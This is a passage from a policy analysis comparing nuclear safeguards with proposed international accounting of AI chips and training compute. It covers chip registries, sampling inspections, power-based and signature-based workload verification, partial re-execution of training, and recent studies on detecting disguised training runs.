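If the same thing had happened to plutonium, the amount needed for a bomb would have fallen from 8 kg in 2019 to about 180 g by 2025. Inspectors still looking for losses of 8 kg would have wasted much of their time. The largest of these training runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the 10^26 threshold, so the factor of 44 may not apply to leading models. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is clearly falling.

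More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, since February 2026.

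A developer can lower a model's loss by using more computation or by using computation better. An inspector counting chip-hours would notice much of an improvement that came from more chips, but could easily miss one that came from better methods. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration: OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research along with more computation. That seems plausible and would make the acceleration less alarming, but part of the improvement would still have come from methods that an account of chips doesn't record.

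The second difficulty is that anyone with a finished model can copy it. A stolen copy leaves the owner's model, chips and chip-hours all accounted for, whereas a theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kg short. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Running a copy takes chips, but possibly far fewer than the developer needed to train the model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale use and acknowledge that dangerous uses of an advanced model might not need to be large-scale.

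Distillation is even harder to account for. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so benefits from computation that someone else paid for. Suppose company A trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it. Company B collects the model's answers and uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that is nearly as good at some tasks. B accurately declares 10^24 FLOP, and A's records show B as a paying customer. Inspectors could fully verify both accounts and still not notice that B had acquired capabilities that once took 100 times as much computation. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking whether developers had used distillation to get round a compute threshold.

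Nothing comparable happens with plutonium. A country cannot make it by asking another country's reactor a large number of questions.

The guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the comparison more broadly. It argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers already get round chip controls and rivals can learn to make chips. It adds that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. If freely available models are good enough for most military and commercial uses, a country has little reason to collect monitored chips.

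Part of this argument is about denying countries a technology, which is different from keeping accounts. Most IAEA inspections take place in countries that already have nuclear material and are entitled to it, so the accounts only have to show whether any has gone missing. Auditors can also check something whose value rises gradually, as tax authorities do with income. But copying and distillation are a problem for accounting itself, because even if the accounts balance perfectly, someone could still have gained a dangerous capability.

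### Moving the threshold

Supporters of compute accounting reply that governments can revise the threshold. Baker's 2023 study already recommended updating it as algorithms became more efficient. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The law allows revisions but has no automatic formula for them.

These two proposals move the number in opposite directions. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Take a leading model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and suppose that the computation needed for the same capability falls as quickly as it did in the small tests by Patel and Han. Two years later:

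- a leading model would take about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP;
- a model as capable as the original would take about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A government that wants to check only the leading models would have to raise its threshold 16-fold, while one worried about what the original model could do would have to cut its threshold by more than two-thirds, and keep cutting. Each cut would bring in more developers and chips, and eventually ordinary consumers, because 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 AI chips of the same generation, by Baker and colleagues' calculation. The IAEA's member states have resisted halving a single figure for plutonium, partly because of the cost, so it is hard to imagine governments cutting a compute threshold every year.

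The most capable systems still need very large clusters of chips, and some improvements in methods even favour the developers with the most chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many of these improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one design saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If that is typical, a small laboratory that learned the leader's methods would gain less from them than the leader did, and small experiments would understate how quickly a threshold for large models goes out of date.

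Belfield expected in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, and that it would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity. A site that large would be very hard to hide. Belfield conceded that the case for compute-based institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could train large models on chips spread across many places.

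Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They think such a system could instead oversee the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand the risks and prepare defences before others catch up. This aim is more modest than that of nuclear safeguards, which are supposed to work for as long as a country stays in the treaty. It makes sense if defences can be ready in time. If no good defence exists, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous when a hundred companies can afford to train one like it.

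Some developers would prefer a different measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that gives OpenAI's figures, the company's chief scientist proposes pretraining loss as a basis for shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers this much better than a limit based only on compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

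Loss is also an incomplete measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models that had nearly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 (GPT-4o) and 149 (o3). Mowshowitz notes that different companies' losses are also hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model divides up text.

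An account of chip-hours at least includes reinforcement learning, which also runs on chips. A company can report loss only for the models it discloses, so inspectors who wanted to rule out a secret model would still have to find out what the chips had been used for. A limit on models' loss would therefore also require compute accounting.

### How much an analogy can prove

The nuclear example is most useful against claims that verification is impossible, because one precedent is enough to show that something can happen. Baker points out that nearly all countries agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is evidence against the claim that rival governments would never reveal where their data centres are. Governments also built up nuclear inspections gradually,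 starting with research reactors.

Showing that accounting for compute would work takes much more than showing that compute shares properties with nuclear material. Baker concludes that, if governments prepare, an AI treaty would face challenges no greater than those nuclear arms control overcame. The preparations include developing a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing company secrets. That is a demanding condition, because the IAEA could base its methods on the physical properties of uranium and plutonium, whereas engineers would have to design a substitute into or around the chips. Baker also reports that the strongest form of nuclear safeguards has had no known major failures, but determined cheats have hardly tested it.

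*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one at a time, which is more informative than asking whether the whole analogy holds. A database of public information about AI rates well because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. An itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the tool closest to material accountancy, gets a low rating for now. Krawec considers the idea sound, but no international body has the power to demand such an inventory, so the first obstacle is political rather than technical.

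A difference between AI and nuclear technology is a serious problem for compute accounting if it removes something that nuclear accounting depends on. The ease of copying a model is one such difference, because a thief can take a copy and leave nothing missing. Computation also leaves no residue, but this might matter less if instruments could record the work as it happened and a government could not falsify the record. AI's wider range of uses, which the AI Frontiers commentary stresses, does not by itself prevent accounting, since most uranium under safeguards also has peaceful uses and inspectors can still count it.

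## How accounts of chips and computation would work

Governments that wanted to account for AI compute would need two ledgers. One would track chips from the factory to the scrapyard, much as a reactor's accounts track fuel assemblies. The other would compare the computation a site performed with what its operator declared. Both ledgers exist only as designs, and no international body keeps either one.

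Counting chips has more support than accounting for computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include re-running declared workloads, which is one of the main ways to check an account of computation.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

Baker describes obligations that states might accept. States would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and report the machines that make such chips. They would keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores and scrapping sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. These sites would serve as the material balance areas of chip accounting.

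Accounting would begin at the plants that make the chips, because that stage has the fewest sites to monitor. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips efficient enough for AI training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A plant could still understate its output, as a state might understate the plutonium its reactors produced. Baker suggests recording production with instruments on the machines, checking what materials the plant buys and monitoring everything that leaves it.

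Plants make many chips on one silicon wafer, then send the wafers elsewhere for cutting and packaging. More companies do this later work than make the wafers, so Shavit proposes a chain of custody that records each holder. If wafers or chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final buyer, its identifier would go into a directory under the buyer's name, and the buyer would have to report any resale or damage.

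An invented data centre shows how the account would balance. It begins the year with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships 8,000 to another site and scraps 4,000. Its books should therefore show:

100,000 + 12,000 − (8,000 + 4,000) = 100,000 chips

If inspectors find only 99,000, the operator has to explain the other 1,000.

An operator could cheat by reporting that it had scrapped chips and then keeping them. Baker suggests that inspectors supervise the destruction. Alternatively, owners could be required to store old chips under supervision until they were obsolete and no longer worth diverting.

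### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors would not have to check all 100,000 chips. If 1,000 are missing or fake and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one, the formula for cans of plutonium gives the number to check:

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) = 299.1

Inspectors would round this up to 300, or 0.3% of the stock. If only 100 chips were missing, they would need to check 2,952. If 1,000 chips were missing from a world stock of 10 million, they would need to check about 30,000. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 30 inspectors could do this in a year.

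Inspectors would choose identifiers at random from the registry and ask the operator to produce those chips. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, which makes it harder to pass off a substitute. Inspectors would also look for signs of physical tampering. If a company did not want inspectors in its data centre, it could remove the storage devices from a server and send the server to a neutral site. Baker adds that operators should have to hold each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. Otherwise they could claim they had just shipped out whichever chip the inspectors asked to see.

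Sampling from the registry can expose missing chips, but it cannot find chips that the operator never registered. Inspectors would therefore also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. They would compare the building with its declared design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms. They would watch the exits during inspections in case staff moved unregistered chips from one room to another.

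Cameras and seals would keep inspectors' results valid between visits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose cameras pointed at the chips, jointly monitored gates and tamper-evident packaging. They estimate that a registry and physical counts could be ready in less than a year, monitored gates in less than two, and tamper-evident packaging in one to five. These estimates assume strong political support, which may be harder to obtain than the equipment.

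Chips could also report their approximate locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, using a secret digital key to prove its identity, and the response times would put an upper limit on its distance from each server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make another device impersonate the chip. The method would also fail for chips with no internet connection, so it could supplement inspections but not replace them.

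Baker estimated that inspecting chips would cost roughly as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Even with 1,000 data centres, the same number of inspections would allow almost three visits a year to each. The comparison is less favourable if inspectors also have to visit many small sites.

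The initial inventory would be the hardest entry to verify, because millions of AI chips already exist and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system that had tracked them. States would have to declare their existing chips, and an inspector who checked only those declarations could be misled as easily as the inspectors in Iraq were. A registry that recorded new chips as they left the factory would gradually cover more of the world's computing power as those chips replaced old ones.

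### Why chip-hours do not reveal operations

For the second ledger, inspectors could count active chip-hours fairly easily, for example with an electricity meter on each server. The industry already bills customers by the chip-hour.

Chip-hours are a poor guide to how much computation took place. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well engineers have written the software. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second could perform up to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. It would perform 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 3.24 × 10^18 at 90%. Much of the difference comes from time the chip spends waiting for data.

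Some of the operations are also repeats, because during training it is often faster to recalculate an intermediate result than to store it and fetch it again. Engineers therefore measure both hardware utilisation, which counts every operation the chip performs, and model utilisation, which leaves out the repeats. When a company declares the size of a training run, it normally counts only the distinct operations, but a sensor on the chip responds to all of them.

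Compute accounting means checking that declared workloads account for nearly all the computation that a known set of chips performed. Baker and colleagues outline three ways to do this with external sensors, each of which makes a different assumption about what inspectors can't measure directly.

### Assuming that the work was efficient

Inspectors could measure active chip-hours and assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The chip-hours that a workload explains would then be:

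chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation)

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and inspectors assume 40% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 69 million chip-hours

If the meters recorded 80 million active chip-hours, the company would have to explain the other 11 million.

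This method depends heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. If the company's engineers reached 50%, the declared run took only 56 million chip-hours. The company could use the remaining 14 million for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the account would still balance. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to assume high utilisation. But if inspectors assume 50% and an honest company manages only 40%, the company will be unable to explain 14 million chip-hours that it spent on the declared run.

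Evaluators at a plutonium plant face the same choice between false alarms and missed losses, but in accounting for compute, evaluators could sometimes help an honest operator become more efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest giving less efficient companies technical assistance, possibly for a fee. A government might object to helping a foreign rival in this way, even though the gains would be limited. Training runs commonly reach about 50% efficiency, so even perfect engineering could only double it.

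Inspectors would also need to know the chip's true peak speed. A manufacturer working with the cheating government could understate it, which would make each declared workload appear to need more chip-hours. Inspectors could check the speed by comparing the chip with one they knew, or by taking a sample chip apart and scanning its circuits.

### Estimating operations from power

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity that the chips used. If P(t) is a chip's power draw and E(t) is the number of operations it performs per joule of energy, then:

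total hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

For steady work, this is simple multiplication. An imaginary chip that draws 500 watts for an hour and performs 10^12 operations per joule would carry out:

500 × 3,600 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

Inspectors would compare this total with the hardware operations that the declared work explains:

hardware operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

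The ratio at the end allows for repeated calculations. If inspectors allow a ratio of 1.2, a declared run of 10^26 FLOP can account for up to 1.2 × 10^26 hardware operations. A company that repeated nothing could use the allowance to hide 2 × 10^25 operations. The strictest rule would set the ratio at 1, but companies would then have to avoid repeating calculations, which would make training considerably less efficient. A ratio of 1 would suit inference (running a finished model), which normally repeats nothing.

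Inspectors would find P(t) much easier to measure than E(t), because the number of operations per joule depends on the type of calculation, how much data the chip moves, its clock speed and its temperature. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta was training Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. An accounting system that aimed for an error of 1% would have to correct for effects this small.

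The same power reading could also fit more than one explanation, such as a certain number of training operations or a different number of inference operations. Suppose one server could have performed either 100 units of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server could have performed either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The company could claim 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, when it had actually performed 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. To prevent this, inspectors would have to reject combinations of claims in which the servers, taken together, were used inefficiently.

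### Matching physical signatures

The third approach relies on patterns over time. A workload produces a physical signature, such as the rise and fall of a chip's power draw or the traffic passing in and out of it. Inspectors would work out what signature a declared workload should have, then count the chip-hours that matched:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature

Inspectors could find the expected signature by running the workload on similar chips or by modelling it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could briefly review the code of an approved workload while recording its power draw. After that, the inspector would need only the power readings to check that the pattern stayed the same.

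A cheating government could try to imitate the approved pattern. Scher and Thiergart point out that it might accept 20% slower training if this made the training look like inference. It might also find a way to finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same signature. Nobody yet knows how hard this would be, so relying on signatures alone would be risky. They would be more useful alongside the first method, because a company that secretly improved its efficiency might also change its power pattern.

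All three methods need trustworthy instruments. The power supply would be the main key measurement point, and inspectors could put one meter on a whole data centre or one on every chip. A single meter would be cheap, but its reading would include the power used by cooling and other equipment. Meters on individual chips would be more accurate, but the operator might have to alter thousands of servers to fit them. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

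Network traffic could provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster, which inspectors could compare with the declared workloads. This could help expose a false declaration at a known site, but it would not help find undeclared sites.

### Re-running a sample of the work

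The calculations above assume that the company performed the workloads it declared. Inspectors could test this by rerunning small parts of those workloads, a method called partial re-execution.

During training, the company would keep a transcript containing its code and settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The company would keep this valuable information to itself and give inspectors only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original file.

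Inspectors would then choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The company would bring the corresponding files to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no connection to the outside world. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspectors would supply and secure the chips, while the company would control all communication out of the cluster and supervise its use. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, start from the first checkpoint and repeat the training up to the second. If W is the set of weights that the company declared and W′ is the set that the cluster produced, the segment passes when:

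‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. Inspectors need it because two honest runs on the same hardware can differ slightly, for example when chips add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would leave the cluster.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related design that could check even smaller pieces of training, in blocks that each cover a few layers of the model and a few steps. A protected area of a processor loads one block, checks its hashes, repeats the model's calculation, works out how the weights should change and updates them. The block fails if a hash does not match or a result differs by more than the tolerance.

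Sampling reduces how much computation inspectors have to repeat. If a company has faked 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments, inspectors need to repeat 59, or about 6% of the original computation, for a 95% chance of finding a fake. But a company could also join the records of two genuine runs, leaving only one false segment where they meet. Inspectors would then have to repeat 950 segments for the same chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, and more computationally intensive tests on a few.

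### Padding and other false declarations

If re-running the declared code on the declared data gives the declared result, that shows the code and data can produce it, but not necessarily that the company originally obtained it that way. A company might hide weights it had calculated earlier in the data, then write "training" code that just copies them out.

Baker and colleagues describe several defences. Inspectors could require the company to prove that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, which would make it much harder to prepare the data in advance. They could also test whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. These tests are less suitable for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data, because the company cannot randomise the order of the data before they exist.

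A company could also overstate the computation its declared work required, by declaring the same job several times or submitting code full of useless calculations that it never ran. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be harder to detect. Finding them may require automated examination of the code inside the trusted cluster.

Inference should be easier to repeat exactly. Inspectors could choose stored prompts at random, run them through the declared model and compare the answers. Engineers can remove most of the variation by fixing the random settings and using whole-number arithmetic. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Privacy might concern users more than this cost, so companies could keep the records for only a few days.

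A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without re-running it or revealing the data, but *OVIG* (2026), another design for checking training, describes current proof systems as needing too much computation for routine use on large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter method for inference. The company commits to a record of all the intermediate results, then reveals only a few entries along randomly chosen paths through the model. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but it provides statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

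### Linking a workload to particular chips

An accurate transcript does not show whether the same chips also did something else. Shavit proposes that each chip keep a small record of its own activity. At random times, its built-in software would save a copy of the model weights in its memory and store a hash of them where the owner could not change it. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the company for the transcript of the training run that produced those weights. If the company had no valid transcript, or the transcript showed a forbidden run, inspectors would have evidence of a violation.

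Inspecting a sample of chips would work best for the largest training runs, because they leave traces on many chips. Shavit imagined a stock of 10 million chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, that saved their weights once every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 chips a year. For a smaller run, the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, they would need to examine 2.4 million a year.

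This approach is vulnerable because the owner has the chips for years and can attack their security features. Shavit relies on inspectors to find the physical damage that most such attacks would leave. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about security features built into AI chips, because researchers have repeatedly defeated those of leading companies. They think separate sensors would be easier to secure and to add to existing chips, but would give less precise results.

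### How much computation a site could hide

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe a real site. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run all year at 40% utilisation. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the site performs:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

As with plutonium, the detectable amount is 3.29 times the standard deviation of the account, if inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last two columns show the chance of an alarm if the operator hid a run of a particular size:

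| Error in the account | Detectable amount | Hidden run of 10^26 FLOP | Hidden run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Almost 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 48% | 7% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need to reduce the error to about 2.4%. With an error of 5%, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would barely raise the chance of an alarm, much like the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in Miller's calculation for Rokkasho.

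Keeping the error to 5% is already demanding, because inspectors would have to know a utilisation of 40% to within two percentage points. If they assumed 40% all year and the operator reached 50%, the operator could hide about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A company or government might also divide a training run among several sites so that each site hid only a little computation. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as if they had one owner. Adding up the accounts would help if the errors at different sites were independent, but not if inspectors used the same mistaken estimate of utilisation everywhere.

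### How soon inspectors would need to notice

If the operator devoted the whole site to a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, the run would take:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

An annual account could therefore close 11 months after the run had finished. A month would be the longest sensible timeliness goal for this site and size of run. That matches the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium, but a state with stolen plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, whereas a company can start using or copying a trained model immediately. To stop the run before it finished, inspectors would have to check more often. With weekly checks, they could discover it when it was about a quarter complete.

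Frequent accounts would be more useful for computation than for a reprocessing plant, because computation leaves no stock to measure at the end of the month. At a reprocessing plant, measuring the plutonium in the tanks and pipes adds an error to every balance. For a monthly account with a 5% error at the imaginary site, the detectable amount would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, one-twelfth of the annual figure.

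Monthly accounts lose that advantage if the operator spreads the run over the year, because the run would then need only about 8% of the site's computation each month. If inspectors made the same mistake about utilisation in every monthly account, adding the accounts together would be no better at detecting the run than a single annual account.

### Which rules need which ledger

Some rules would not require inspectors to know anything about what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cap on how much computing power each country or company may own. Inspectors would have to check the declared chips and look for undeclared ones, but they could ignore the workloads. Limits on use would require much more:

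| Rule | Ledger of chips | Ledger of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may own more than a set amount of computing power | Needed | Not needed |
| A company must really run the model it says it runs | Not needed | Checks on the declared work only |
| Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Needed | Needed for chips that could take part in training |
| Nobody may train or widely deploy a model without agreed tests | Needed | Needed for all large-scale use |

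The second rule needs so little because it concerns only work the company has declared. The last two rules forbid something, so inspectors have to establish that it did not happen on any chips they know about, and that there are no large groups of chips they don't know about. An error in either ledger would weaken their conclusion.

Governments could reduce the work by making some chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections outside it. Such a group could still answer text prompts but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. The limits might have to be strict enough to interfere with legitimate uses, such as generating video.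 They might also become less effective if new training methods need less communication.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Inspectors could then rely on a count of the chips and a meter reading close to zero, but the owners could not use the chips at all.

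## What tests and counts show about accounting for compute

Most of the measurements needed for compute accounting date from 2026, and most come from single chips under researchers' control. An outside observer can usually tell whether such a chip is training a model. The evidence is much weaker on how much computation a chip has done, and weaker still on undeclared chips.

### Recognising training on a single chip

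Early tests involved cooperative users. Ansari describes classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in a dataset covering ten kinds of model. Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on operators who disguised their work.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in measurements can reveal AI training. They used nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a data-centre chip. They took nine measurements once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference, and 185 of other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3%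 of the non-training runs, so a site with 1,000 harmless jobs a day might produce about 30 false alarms.

The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs. Over five rounds they invented new disguises, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Its accuracy averaged 92% on types of disguise absent from its training data, but fell to 43% in the hardest case. A classifier trained on data from one model of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on the others.

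All these figures assume that the chip's measurements have not been falsified. The measurements are normally collected by software that the operator controls, and hardware to protect them from tampering does not exist yet.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the chip's brief update of the model's weights, which never happens during inference.

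They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, and the other between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the lower rate to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote that rule for that disguise, so the figure is poor evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

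Both classifiers learned from examples of training, but Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the signature approach, in which inspectors record the permitted work and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an operator who interfered with the original recordings could make the monitor miss hidden training without any warning.

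At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours for each chip, the imaginary data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three a second. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because Kimpson estimated it from only one alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that the number of chips working together is a reliable sign, because a state could break a large job into small ones.

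### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be intrusive and expensive. A meter on the building's power supply would be simpler, and it might pick up the regular rise and fall in power use during large training runs. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate together and less while they exchange results, and they repeat this cycle about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Judging each of the day's 288 five-minute periods separately would produce about three false alarms a day, so they also developed a test that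 combines evidence from successive periods. That test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

Only one of the eight disguises tested often defeated the detector, and only in an extreme form. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day.

This disguise didn't slow the chips down, but it made the training less effective. In an experiment with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computation to get the same result. The extra computation would make the run easier to find in an account of total computation, so two imperfect checks can be much stronger together than either is alone. If the imaginary site's annual account has an error of 5%, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would set off an alarm 48% of the time. If the disguise increased the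 run to 1.93 × 10^26 FLOP, the chance would rise to 92%.

The study simulated all its power readings. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but had to build their own model of inference and did not check it against real power data. Other work with a regular rhythm, including some kinds of inference, can also set off the detector. The 1% false-alarm rate would apply to a real building only if its ordinary work resembled the simulation.

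### What a power meter leaves unexplained

Detecting that training took place is easier than measuring how much computation a chip performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives a worst-case limit on how much hidden computation a chip could do without its total energy use contradicting the operator's declaration. This limit is the closest thing compute accounting has to the expected measurement error for a nuclear plant, which is a standard deviation.

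In measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the energy for one operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of 25, depending mostly on the precision of the number format. Inspectors therefore cannot use an energy meter to distinguish a few operations that each use a lot of energy from many that each use little. Even if they knew the number format of the declared work, they could not use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's whole capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

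That limit combines several worst cases that might never occur together, so the researchers also tried to hide work on a real chip. They hid work amounting to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain.

Inspectors can lower the limit by learning more or by making assumptions about the hidden work. The last column of this table applies each limit to all 100,000 chips at the imaginary site for a year:

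| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Hidden work they cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | At the imaginary site |
|---|---:|---:|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The energy the declared work really needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI calculations tested | 0.071 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
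| The chip is never cold and idle | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the last row leaves room for almost two runs of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors need to know each chip's clock speed even to reach the second row, and nobody has a deployable way to measure it independently. Without that measurement, re-running the work leaves the limit at about one whole chip.

The conversion to a whole site is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate a limit for many chips together and took their energy readings from the chip rather than from an external meter. Some of the hidden work in the table would also use a low-precision format that they consider unsuitable for a leading model's main training. If inspectors could assume 16-bit arithmetic, which such training normally uses, the limit in the first row would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. The result is still a serious problem for any plan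 to account for computation with power meters alone. It is more credible because one of the researchers, Baker, was the lead author of the working paper that proposed such accounts.

### Repeating part of the work

Checking declared training by repeating parts of it has worked on models far smaller than the leading ones, which have hundreds of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) or more. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Across 2,700 runs, some genuine and some falsified, they checked statistics from the training and repeated randomly chosen segments.

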